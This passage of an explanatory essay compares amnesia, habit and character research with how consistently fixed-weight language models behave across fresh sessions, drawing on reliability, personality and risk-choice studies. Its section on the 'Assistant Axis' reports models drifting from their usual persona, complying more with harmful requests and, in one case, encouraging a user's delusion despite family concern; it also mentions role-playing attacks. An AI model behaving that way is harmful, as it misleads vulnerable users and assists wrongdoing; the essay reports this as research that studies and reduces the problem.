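Later work made the contrast less clear. Amnesic patients learn as well as healthy people early in this kind of training but can fall behind later, perhaps because healthy people begin to notice and remember the rules. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, concluded that success in the weather task depends on conscious processes such as testing hypotheses. *Dissociating habit and recollection* confirmed that Parkinson's patients have trouble with habit learning, but it also found some trouble with recollection, which it attributed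 to the frontal lobes.

Bayley, Frascino and Squire (2005), in *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness*, studied two patients, E.P. and G.P., who had extensive damage to the medial temporal lobe and no working declarative memory. They could hardly have carried a conscious strategy from one session to the next. The researchers showed them eight pairs of objects, one pair at a time. One object in each pair was always the correct choice. Healthy people soon memorise the answers, but E.P. and G.P. learned them slowly over many weeks. At the start of each session neither could describe the task, the instructions or the objects, yet they went on to choose correctly.

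The patients' learning was rigid. When the researchers put all 16 objects together and asked the patients to sort the correct ones from the rest, performance collapsed, although the objects and the right answers had not changed. The patients had learned a response to a particular display and could not use it as knowledge about the objects. Larry Squire, one of the researchers, thinks habit learning matters just as much in healthy people. BioEd Online's *Humans learn without explicit thought* quotes his view that it is where "our preferences, dispositions, skills" arise. The experiment concerns choices between pairs of objects, so it is far from enough to establish that broader claim.

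Studies of amnesia also involve very few people, which makes it easy to miss a real difference. De Wit and colleagues collected 17 comparisons of procedural learning between healthy older people and patients with Alzheimer's disease or the milder memory loss that often precedes it. Most conclusions that procedural learning was intact were based on finding no statistically significant difference. The patients learned more than the healthy group in nine of the 17 comparisons, but the estimates ranged from about 0.9 standard deviations in the patients' favour to about 0.9 in the healthy group's favour. Some unconscious learning also seems to need the medial temporal lobe. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* cites studies in which damage there impaired the unconscious learning of complex sequences. So the evidence supports a separate capacity for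 slow habit learning, but not the claim that every kind of unconscious learning survives amnesia.

### Character without recollection

Choosing between two objects is very different from being honest or patient. The psychologist Stanley Klein and several collaborators studied something closer to these traits by asking whether amnesic patients know what they are like. A person might judge that she is generous by recalling generous things she has done, or by consulting a general summary of her character without recalling any episode. Healthy people have both the memories and the summary, so we can't tell from their answers which they use.

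Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, studied W.J., an 18-year-old student who had hit her head and temporarily lost her memory of about six or seven months, including her first term at college. She rated what she had been like that term both during the amnesia and after her memory returned, and the two sets of ratings agreed. However, she may have relied on memories of herself at school, which she had kept.

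That explanation fails for K.C., who lost all his episodic memories in a motorcycle accident. The psychologist Endel Tulving twice asked him which traits on a list described him, and his two sets of answers agreed 78% of the time. His answers agreed with his mother's description of him 73% of the time.

The most detailed case is D.B., a 78-year-old man whose heart stopped while he was playing basketball, depriving his brain of oxygen. In *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002) gave him 24 words, such as "lonely" and "river", and asked for a personal memory connected with each. Two healthy people of similar age produced a memory for every word, while D.B. produced no genuine memories. His knowledge of facts was also impaired. He answered 42% of questions about his own life correctly, compared with 92% for the healthy pair, and placed the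 discovery of America in the 1800s.

D.B. then rated himself on 60 traits twice, a week apart. The researchers measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Ratings compared | D.B. | Healthy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Self, first week and second week | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Self, and by own child | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Own child, and by the child of themselves | 0.23 | 0.61 |

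D.B. described himself about as consistently as the healthy pair did, and agreed with his daughter about as well as they agreed with their children. Flattery does not explain these results, because he accepted 14 unflattering descriptions, such as "prejudiced" and "ungrateful", and his self-ratings correlated at only 0.30 with the ratings the other two children gave their own parents. But his description of his daughter no longer matched her own, which suggests that knowledge of his own traits had survived separately from knowledge of other people's.

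This is good evidence that a person can know their character without recalling their life, but weaker evidence that the self-description is up to date. D.B.'s daughter had known him for decades and may have been describing the father she remembered. *Who Are You?* distinguished between past and present selves in seven patients who could no longer form new declarative memories. The patients' self-ratings stayed stable across five repeat tests over a year, but their caregivers rated them differently. Much of the disagreement went away when the caregivers rated the patients as they had been before the injury.

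Klein, Cosmides and Costabile found the same problem in K.R., a woman with severe Alzheimer's disease, who knew what her personality had been before the illness but could not update that knowledge. They contrast her with patients such as K.C., who could update their self-image, so amnesia does not always prevent this. When it does, the patient's self-descriptions are very consistent but out of date.

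Relatives' reports also show that personality can change. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, K.C. was an outgoing thrill-seeker before the accident and became polite, friendly and reserved, though his injuries extended well beyond the hippocampus. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports changes that close relatives saw in five patients with hippocampal damage since the illness. Two of the largest were that the patients were more easily overwhelmed and more dependent. Some of this may be a sensible response to amnesia, since people who can't remember recent events need help with daily life.

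Other patients remember their past but still act unreliably. *Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) reviews research on people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Many have normal intelligence, yet they repeatedly enter bad business deals or unsuitable relationships. In a card game with good and bad decks, some can say which decks lose money but keep choosing them. Conversely, some patients with profound amnesia learn to avoid the bad decks.

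These findings weaken the inference that an AI with no recollection of earlier occasions will lack stable behaviour. The second premise of the case for memory is that something from the earlier occasion must persist. In these patients, habits and traits persist without any recollection of the occasions that formed them. A fixed model's weights also persist, so the loss of Monday's context is no reason to expect its usual manner to change overnight.

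The comparison only partly supports the fixed model. E.P. and G.P. acquired new habits after their injuries, over weeks of sessions they had forgotten, whereas a fixed model acquires none. Recollection still matters for anything that happened only once, such as a promise. A person of excellent character who has forgotten a promise doesn't know to keep it. The accountant's correction about the financial year also happened only once. A habit-learning system might need weeks of repetition to absorb it, and amnesic patients often repeat their own wrong guesses in the meantime.

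### How a habit forms

A habit begins as a deliberate action. Someone decides to run in the mornings, and at first has to remember the plan and talk themselves into it. If the run regularly follows the same event, such as finishing their coffee, that event becomes a *cue*. A satisfying result, or *reward*, makes them more likely to repeat the action. After enough repetitions in the same setting, they finish their coffee and put on their running shoes with little thought about whether to run that day.

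A habit can look exactly like a deliberate choice. Experimenters tell them apart by changing the value of the reward. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025) describes the standard test with a rat that has learned to press a lever for sunflower seeds. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat some seeds along with an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to find the seeds repulsive. If the rat stops pressing when it returns to the lever, it was pressing to get seeds, and psychologists call the action *goal-directed*. If it keeps pressing even though it no longer wants the seeds, the pressing is a habit cued by the lever.

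Rats with a little training usually stop pressing, but rats with a great deal of training often continue. As training goes on, control of the action shifts from the inner part of the striatum to the outer part, which makes the response faster but less flexible. Researchers disagree about what the habit system stores. On one account, it keeps a running estimate of how much reward the action has brought, much like the single value in the halfway learner. Making the rat sick elsewhere does not change that estimate, so the rat keeps pressing. On the other account, repetition alone strengthens the link between cue and response, regardless of the size of past rewards.

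In the human version, people learn two actions that earn different foods, then eat as much as they like of one food. Ness and Calabrese explain that a person acting on goals will then favour the action that earns the other food. The shift to habit with long training has been harder to show in people than in rats. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, but in 2018 the psychologist Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments that failed to produce it. A few days at a computer may be too little training to build a habit that overrides a goal.

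Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, followed habits in ordinary life instead. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy action and tie it to a daily event, such as eating fruit with lunch or running before dinner. For 84 days the volunteers reported whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's scores:

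y = a − be^(−cx)

Here y is automaticity on day x, a is the level it approaches, b is the distance from the starting level to a, and c sets how quickly y approaches a. The curve reaches 95% of a when be^(−cx) has shrunk to a/20, so x = −ln(a/(20b))/c.

Suppose an invented volunteer starts at 4 and levels off at 40, with c at 0.0438. The score reaches about 17 after ten days, 30 after thirty days, and 38, or 95% of the final level, after 66. Each day closes about 4% of the remaining gap, whereas the halfway learner closes half of it with each observation. Early repetitions therefore add far more than later ones, and missing a day has little effect. In the actual volunteers' data, too, one missed opportunity made no material difference.

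The median time for people to reach 95% of their maximum automaticity was 66 days, with a range of 18 to 254. The popular figure of 66 days deserves caution. Of the 82 volunteers who stayed in the study, only 39 had scores that fitted the curve well, and they also tended to perform the action more consistently. Any time above 84 days was an extrapolation, because the study had ended by then. Participants also rated the automaticity of their own behaviour, which is hard to observe in oneself.

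*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies with 2,601 participants. Only four measured how long a habit took to form. One found a median of 59 days for healthy eating, with a range of 4 to 335, but only 23% of its participants reached the threshold for a habit. In another, stretching became habitual after an average of 106 days when done in the morning and 154 when done in the evening. The reviewers rated 11 of the 20 studies at high risk of bias. The research supports an estimate of months, with very large differences between people, and contradicts the old rule of thumb that 21 days are enough.

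*What is habit and how can it be used* (2024) concludes that forming a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting change in behaviour. People can keep up a behaviour by repeatedly deciding to do it, and their intentions can override a habit.

### When habits go wrong

Habits make people steadier partly because they do not depend on mood. A habitual runner may put on her shoes before she notices that she would rather stay in. Wang and Monterosso cite evidence that the people who report the fewest problems with self-control are unusual in how much of their behaviour is habitual, not in how well they can override impulses.

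The same insensitivity causes slips when circumstances change. Someone who starts a new job may drive to the old office while thinking about something else. An American who moves to Britain may look the wrong way for traffic, which is more dangerous because drivers often have no time to think. Such slips are most likely when people are hurried or distracted. According to Ness and Calabrese, people who are stressed before learning a task also rely more on habit and respond less to changes in what their actions are worth.

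People usually correct a pure slip once they notice it, as the driver does by turning round. But a smoker who realises she is on her way to buy cigarettes does not always go home. Wang and Monterosso use this difference to argue that most "bad habits" combine automatic behaviour with temptation. Small daily payments for not smoking help people to stop, which shows that they are still responding to rewards. Other researchers hold that a strong enough habit controls behaviour completely, and that the craving is an explanation people give themselves afterwards.

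People can also repeat a past choice because they remember it. A person facing a decision like last week's may recall what she decided and do the same again to save effort. This looks like habit but depends on recollecting the earlier decision, so amnesia would remove it. There is a good case here that memory keeps behaviour stable, since people rely on it to keep to a considered decision before it has become habitual.

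### Why the brain learns at two speeds

A habit system that takes months to learn is poorly suited to remembering where one parked this morning. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly gave a general reason why a brain would need a fast learning system as well as a slow one, in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. Their theory concerns the hippocampus and cortex, but any learner faces the problem it addresses, as a small change to the halfway rule shows.

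A learner that moves towards each observation by a fixed fraction s of the distance cannot both keep a steady estimate and adapt quickly to change. If the observations vary at random around a steady average, the variance of its estimate will in the long run be s/(2 − s) times that of a single observation. This is one-third for a learner that moves halfway each time and about one thirty-ninth for one that moves one-twentieth of the way, so the slower learner's estimate of the average is much steadier. But if the average suddenly changes, the slower learner needs 45 observations to close over 90% of the gap, while the halfway learner needs four.

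A further problem is that a network with many connections stores many facts in the same connections, so learning a new fact can disrupt old ones. McClelland and colleagues showed this with a simulated network that had learned facts about plants and animals, for example that a robin can fly. When they trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, it learned quickly but lost much of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the old examples, it learned more slowly and kept its earlier knowledge almost intact.

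In their theory, the brain gets the benefits of both fast and slow learning by dividing the work between the hippocampus and the cortex. The hippocampus stores a new experience at once, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other experiences. It then replays the experience many times, including during sleep, so that the cortex can mix it with older material and adjust its connections a little each time. General knowledge builds up in the cortex, and no single event can overturn it.

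H.M.'s losses fit this picture. An operation on his hippocampus took away some recent memories and nearly all his ability to learn new things, but left his older knowledge of the world. Headley and Paré describe more direct evidence from brain recordings. During deep sleep, the hippocampus produces short bursts of activity that repeat patterns from earlier experience, often together with matching activity in the cortex. Similar bursts occur when an awake animal pauses, and disrupting these bursts makes animals do worse on a spatial memory task.

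The division is probably less strict than the 1995 theory suggests. Dorothy Tse and colleagues (2007) trained rats for weeks to find different flavours of food at different places in an arena. The rats could then learn a new pairing of flavour and place in one trial, and they still remembered it after the researchers damaged the hippocampus two days later. The cortex can apparently learn fast when something new fits what it has already learned. Researchers also dispute whether old personal memories ever become fully independent of the hippocampus. Gunasekara and colleagues cite one study in which damage to the medial temporal lobe impaired personal memories from every period of life, and another in which the old ones were intact.

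Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution and Episodic Memory*, argue that episodes remain useful after a person has formed a general summary from them, because they let the person reconsider the summary when they learn something new. Someone who discovers that a generous friend was spending stolen money can think back to the friend's gifts and see them differently. Someone who remembered only that the friend was generous could not do this. D.B. could describe his own character, but he could not check the description against memories of anything he had done.

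### How stable character really is

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel questioned an assumption behind the evidence so far, that people have stable characters for memory and habit to sustain. Reviewing decades of research, he found that scores on personality tests rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had given thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty on one test correlated with honesty on another at only about 0.23, so cheating at a puzzle was a weak predictor of whether the same child would take money.

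The philosopher John Doris built on such findings in *Lack of Character* (2002). One of his main examples is John Darley and Daniel Batson's 1973 experiment with seminary students. Each student walked to another building to give a talk and passed a man slumped in a doorway. Among those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late. Doris concludes that few people have broad traits, such as compassion, that show in all sorts of circumstances. He allows that they may have narrow ones, such as honesty in exams or courage at sea, that stay the same as long as the situation does. This is roughly what we would expect if much of character consists of responses tied to cues.

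Defenders of the idea of character reply that a single act is a poor measure of a person. If one act correlates with another at r, then the average of n acts correlates with the average of n others at nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), provided all the acts are equally related. With r at 0.2, averages of ten acts correlate at 0.71 and averages of 25 at 0.86. Both sides' figures can therefore be right. Two colleagues may differ consistently in how helpful they are over a year, even though nobody can say which of them will help on a given afternoon. The yearly average is therefore not much use to someone who needs help that afternoon.

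Long-term studies show that these average differences last. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 studies that had measured people's traits more than once. Over just under seven years, the correlation between measurements was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at around age 30, and 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70. These correlations measure how far people keep their places relative to one another, so they could stay high even if everyone in a group became more conscientious with age. Most of the studies used questionnaires, which measure people's general impressions of themselves or others, and *Who Are You?* shows that a stable impression can be wrong.

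Changes in character add up over a lifetime. Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016) traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated their character at 14, and collected new ratings at 77 from the participants and people who knew them well. They found no significant correlation between the ratings made 63 years apart. The change of raters probably lowered the correlation, and a study this small could miss a weak one, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that character is fixed by adolescence.

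Mischel came to think that people are consistent in a more specific way than trait words such as "aggressive" suggest. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he had observers record children's behaviour throughout a summer camp. One boy might regularly hit out when other children teased him but give in when an adult told him off, while another did the reverse. The two boys would get the same overall score for aggression, but each boy's pattern tended to recur over the weeks. If adults are similar, a good part of the reliability that employers see in their staff depends on staff facing the same situations at work each day.

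## How consistent a model is when every session starts afresh

A fixed model starts every session with the same weights, much as an employee arrives each morning with the same skills and habits. How consistently the model behaves depends on how much of each answer is determined by the weights rather than by chance or the wording of the question.

### Weights as dispositions

A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits in the cupboard, because it would break if somebody dropped it, and its fragility doesn't depend on any record of earlier falls. An honest cashier would hand back an extra £10 note even if no customer had ever overpaid her before.

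The weights of a language model give it dispositions in this sense. They fix a probability for each possible next token in any context, including contexts that nobody will ever type. A model that tends to refuse requests for forged prescriptions keeps that tendency when nobody is using it and into the next session.

Training also resembles the way people acquire habits. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building. Similarly, a developer who wants a polite model has it produce many answers and rewards the polite ones, and each reward shifts the model's weights slightly. The model usually can't recall this training, just as the amnesic patients E.P. and G.P. couldn't describe the sessions that had taught them which object to choose.

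A model's tendencies differ from human habits in several ways that affect reliability. People's habits change with practice. Each morning run makes the next one a little more automatic, and a habit may fade when the person stops practising. Using a fixed model doesn't change its tendencies, so the model can't pick up good or bad habits as it works.

Habits in the psychologist's strict sense also persist when goals change. An overtrained rat, for example, keeps pressing a lever for seeds it no longer wants. Language models respond much more to their circumstances. If a model is told that the customer hates bullet points, it drops most of them. In this respect the weights are more like a person's skills and general knowledge than like a habit. But this flexibility also means that anything in the context can change the answer, including things that shouldn't.

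A strong habit produces one response to its cue, whereas a model's weights assign probabilities to possible responses. If a model gives one answer a 70% chance and another 30%, its answers can keep changing for months while those probabilities stay the same. When a user complains that the model has contradicted itself, both answers may have come from the same unchanged disposition.

Finally, a person practises being one person, whereas a language model first learns to continue text by every kind of writer. Anthropic describes later training as picking one character, the helpful Assistant, from an enormous cast. The other characters are still in the weights, and some contexts bring them out.

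### A nurse who remembers no patient

A nurse who kept all her skills but woke each morning with no memory of any patient would still wash her hands, check each dose against the patient's weight, and notice when a wound looked infected. If one patient came in on Monday and another came in with the same symptoms on Tuesday, she would probably give them much the same care. A rude patient on Monday would not make her short-tempered with anyone on Tuesday.

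Her colleagues would soon notice some gaps. She can't tell that a man looks paler than he did yesterday, and she doesn't know that she promised to phone his daughter. A good chart would fill many of these gaps, because they are gaps in information.

A different problem arises when her skills leave a choice open. Suppose two dressings suit a wound equally well, but switching between them slows the healing. She may use one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, because her training doesn't favour either. An ordinary nurse avoids this by remembering which one she used the day before.

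The nurse can therefore act consistently without memory when her skills determine the answer. When several answers would do, or the arguments are finely balanced, she may decide differently from day to day, and more skill helps only if it includes a way of breaking ties. If a model's weights work like her skills, its separate sessions should agree on clear cases and differ on open ones.

### Fifteen models, five attempts each

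Rabanser and colleagues measured how often separate attempts at a task end the same way. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks came from two *benchmarks*, or standard test sets. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, so most of the remaining variation came from numerical causes such as rounding.

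An agent's outcome consistency is again the average of (2p − 1)² across all tasks, where p is now the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts end the same way, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Using five attempts slightly overstates an erratic agent's consistency. An agent with exactly a 50% chance of success on each task would score close to 0 with many attempts per task, but five attempts can't split evenly, and it averages 0.2.

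Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the corrected results, in which the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87. (An early draft of the study used a formula that scored a task 0 unless all five attempts at it ended the same way, so older accounts give lower figures.) The corrected scores imply that two attempts picked at random from an agent's five both succeeded or both failed about 72% of the time for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent. The measure counts two failures as agreement even if the agent went wrong in different ways.

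Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and how much computing power they used was hard to predict, especially on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Their reliability improved somewhat on τ-bench, which is more structured.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem, so its attempts differ more. The scoring method may also be part of the explanation, because an agent that always fails a task scores as well as one that always succeeds, and weaker models fail more. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80. At that accuracy its score could not have fallen below about 0.4, whereas an agent that succeeds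 half the time can score almost 0. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, had an accuracy of 50.3%.

Consistency also isn't always what people want. Someone looking for ideas would have little use for an agent that offered the same five every time.

### The same question in other words

Two users with the same question rarely type the same words. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded tasks without changing their meaning, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their normal accuracy. Most kept at least 95% when the researchers made the tools fail, so rewording often lowered accuracy more than tool failures did.

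Average accuracy can hide much of the effect of rewording a question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. Rewording switched many individual answers between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%, but overall accuracy usually changed only a little because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Models often answered at least one version of a question correctly, which suggests that they had the knowledge but that some wordings failed to bring it out.

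Recent models can be far more consistent when they can calculate the answer. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of play-money tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15, asked 50 times at each amount, and estimated the amount at which the model switched from the gamble to the sure option. A player who cares only about the average payoff switches at about 10, and a cautious player switches at a lower amount.

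Over repeated runs, the switching points of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had standard deviations below 0.04 tokens, and rewording the question hardly moved them. Claude Opus 5 was less steady. Its standard deviation was 0.31, and its switching point ranged over almost a whole token across different wordings, even after the researchers had set aside the most extreme fifth of the results. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable, but on these measures a higher figure means more variation.)

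Mikaelson and colleagues doubt that this steadiness reflects a settled attitude to risk. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models became steadier and also moved closer to the choice with the best average payoff. Earlier models came closer to that choice when they saw all the options together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. The researchers infer that newer models are steady because they calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is worded.

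Their realistic scenarios fit the example of the nurse. In some, a low result would trigger a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge. Models were cautious in these cases, and rewording changed their switching points by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardized scale. In others, a low result meant only less revenue or fewer trips, and nothing in the text settled whether the model should aim for the highest number or hold back. Rewording these scenarios moved the switching points by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is steady when the situation points to a single rule, whatever that rule is, and otherwise decides afresh in each response, as the nurse does with her two dressings.

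A model can be steady on one kind of question without being steady across all kinds. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored risk when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept a sure sum about 8% below the average payoff. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 tokens when playing for itself and at 7.76 when choosing for a person. Each child at Mischel's summer camp similarly had a stable pattern that varied with the situation. Anyone who tested a model only on small bets would misjudge how it handles large ones. All the gambles had even odds, and the results may not carry over to agents whose choices have real consequences.

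### Whether a model has a stable character

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to 25 models with public weights. The models rated from 1 to 5 how well statements such as "Is a reliable worker" described them, and the researchers put the questions in 250 different orders. Larger models' ratings varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 points. The researchers concluded that current models may lack the foundations for truly consistent behaviour.

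That conclusion is too strong for a model that starts every session afresh. In the main test, the order of the questions mattered only because each model's earlier questions and answers stayed in its context. The variation therefore shows how earlier questions affect later answers within a session, which can't happen when every question has its own session.

Rewording caused variation even when each question stood alone. Keeping the earlier related questions and answers in the context reduced that variation in the four largest models in this comparison, but greatly increased it in the 19 smaller ones. The larger models' results give some support to the case for memory.

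Tosato and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering usually made the ratings more variable, because the model produced different justifications each time. But Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models. Reasoning probably helps when it leads to one right answer, as it does with a sum or a question about a refund policy, but there is no single right answer to whether a language model "tends to be quiet".

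Models differ widely in how steadily they rank values. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), models sorted the same items ten times. At temperature 0, the average correlation between sortings was 1.000 for two Qwen3 models and 0.997 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. The paper warns against treating stability as a sign of human-like values, since a model can produce the same ranking every time even if its values are structured nothing like a person's.

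Questionnaires written for people may not measure anything similar in a model. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues raise this doubt about the widely used Big Five personality tests in *Personality Without Persons?* (2026). *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes research in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on such a test stayed stable for about four months, across two versions of the model, but shifted when the instructions assigned it a character. The stable scores may therefore reflect an unchanging prompt as much as a lasting trait. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores varied much more than people's and proposed treating a model's traits as a distribution of possible responses, which suits a system whose weights produce probabilities.

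A model's description of itself can also differ from its behavior. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played assigned characters through long conversations. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the models' self-ratings for the strongest characters rose by only 0.2 points on average, while observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed those characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the wording of the assignment. This gap resembles the one in the amnesic patients whose self-ratings stayed the same while their caregivers disagreed with them. Researchers need to observe a model's behavior to know whether its character lasts.

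### Drift within a conversation

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to track a model's character through its *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations of three models with public weights as the models answered questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from the activations of the model's ordinary Assistant character. They call the resulting direction in the space of activations the *Assistant Axis*. The further a response lies towards the Assistant end, the more closely the model resembles its usual self.

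The researchers then had other AI models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with programming or writing, but moved well away from it when users described emotional troubles, as if to a therapist, or pressed them about the nature of AI.

Moving away from the Assistant matters because some of the other characters behave badly. The further a model was from the Assistant after one turn, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful request on the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. In one simulated conversation, Qwen 3 32B began with cautious remarks about whether it was aware. It ended by encouraging a user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind, even though the user had said their family was worried.

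The drift looks more like a reaction to the situation than a newly formed habit. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation, and much less on its previous position. After Qwen had taken on the role of an insider-trading broker, a series of practical questions returned it to its normal range, and it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Earlier conversation still has an indirect effect because it influences the user's latest message.

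Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes one proposed reason, that developers never fully define this character and the model fills in the rest from very mixed material. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping activations within their usual range, which cut harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

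These were fairly small models talking to simulated users, so the leading commercial products may drift by quite different amounts. But drift of this kind ends with the session, and the next user starts with the ordinary Assistant.

### What a fresh start prevents

People carry the effects of one case into the next, even when the cases are unrelated. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler’s Fallacy*, found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires all tended to avoid making the same decision twice in a row, whatever the merits of the cases. Judges who had just granted asylum were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject the next applicant.

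Chen and colleagues' preferred explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar results is unlikely to continue by chance. A judge who has approved several strong applications in a row may feel that a weak one is due. The effect was stronger after longer runs, among less experienced people, and when successive cases were similar or close together in time. The researchers could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary application looks worse after an excellent one.

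On either explanation, memory makes the judge less consistent, because the same application can succeed or fail depending on who came before. A fixed model that is given each case in a separate session can't make this mistake, since it has no previous case to react to. If a program feeds it 200 applications in one long conversation, it does have previous cases to react to, and the questionnaire results suggest that their order can then affect its decisions too.

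People also vary for reasons unrelated to the previous case. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the term *occasion noise* for differences between one person's judgements of the same case at different times, and they list mood, tiredness and the weather among the causes. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen (2007) asked seven experienced software professionals to estimate, over three months, how long 60 programming tasks would take, and included six of the tasks twice without telling them. The two estimates a person gave for the same task differed by 71% on average.

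A model's answers can vary because of random sampling, rounding errors and changes in wording, though not because of mood or fatigue. These studies used tasks too different to show whether people or models vary more. If the software professionals had remembered their first estimates, they would probably have repeated many of them, which would have made their answers much more consistent without making them more accurate.

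### Ten rulings on one question

An example shows the difference between agreement and accuracy. Suppose a landlord uses a model to decide whether a lease allows dogs. Ten tenants with identical leases ask, each in a separate session. The model answers yes or no, and each answer has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others.

Two sessions agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰, or about 0.35. Suppose instead that the model remembers its first ruling and follows it in the other nine sessions.

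| | Ten separate sessions | First ruling remembered and followed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct rulings | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that two rulings agree | 82% | 100% |
| Chance that all ten agree | 35% | 100% |
| Chance that all ten are correct | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Memory has made the model more consistent but no more accurate. On average, nine in ten tenants get the right answer with or without it. Some people will think the consistency is worth having. Treating identical tenants differently is unfair, and courts follow precedent partly for that reason. But in one case in ten, the model with memory gives every tenant the wrong answer.

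Following the first ruling also makes mistakes harder to notice. With separate sessions, there is a 65% chance that at least two tenants get different answers, and once they compare them, the landlord will learn that something is wrong. When every session repeats the first ruling, the answers agree even if they are wrong.

The landlord can do better by waiting until three separate sessions have ruled, then recording the majority's ruling. The chance that the majority is correct is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. If every later session follows the recorded ruling, all the tenants get the same answer, and the risk that it is wrong falls from 10% to 2.8%.

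Higher accuracy would also reduce the need for memory. If the model were right 99% of the time, ten separate sessions would all agree about 90% of the time, and at 99.9% accuracy, about 99% of the time. In *New Paper*, an essay on their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unreliability stops mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level.

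The example assumes that errors in different sessions are independent, which is often untrue because every session uses the same weights. A model may get the same questions wrong every time, like the more consistent of the two refund agents. Its sessions then agree without sharing any memory, and a majority vote does not correct the errors. If it gets the lease question wrong in this way, it will mislead every tenant who asks until somebody changes the weights or the instructions.

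## Learning from mistakes with and without memory

A correction can reach a model in three ways, one of which is to change the weights or instructions of every copy. The three ways differ in how long the effect lasts and how many people benefit.

### Three routes of correction

Suppose an airline's booking agent reads 04/05 as 5 April, but the British customer meant 4 May. The customer notices the wrong date before paying and points it out, and the agent finds the right flight. This is correction *within one attempt*, and the agent needs only its context to do it. Something other than a person can also show the agent its mistake, as when a programming agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again.

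Correction *across one agent's attempts* means the same customer also gets the right date next month. A human travel agent would remember. An AI agent needs either a note saying that this customer writes the day first, or weights that changed after the first conversation.

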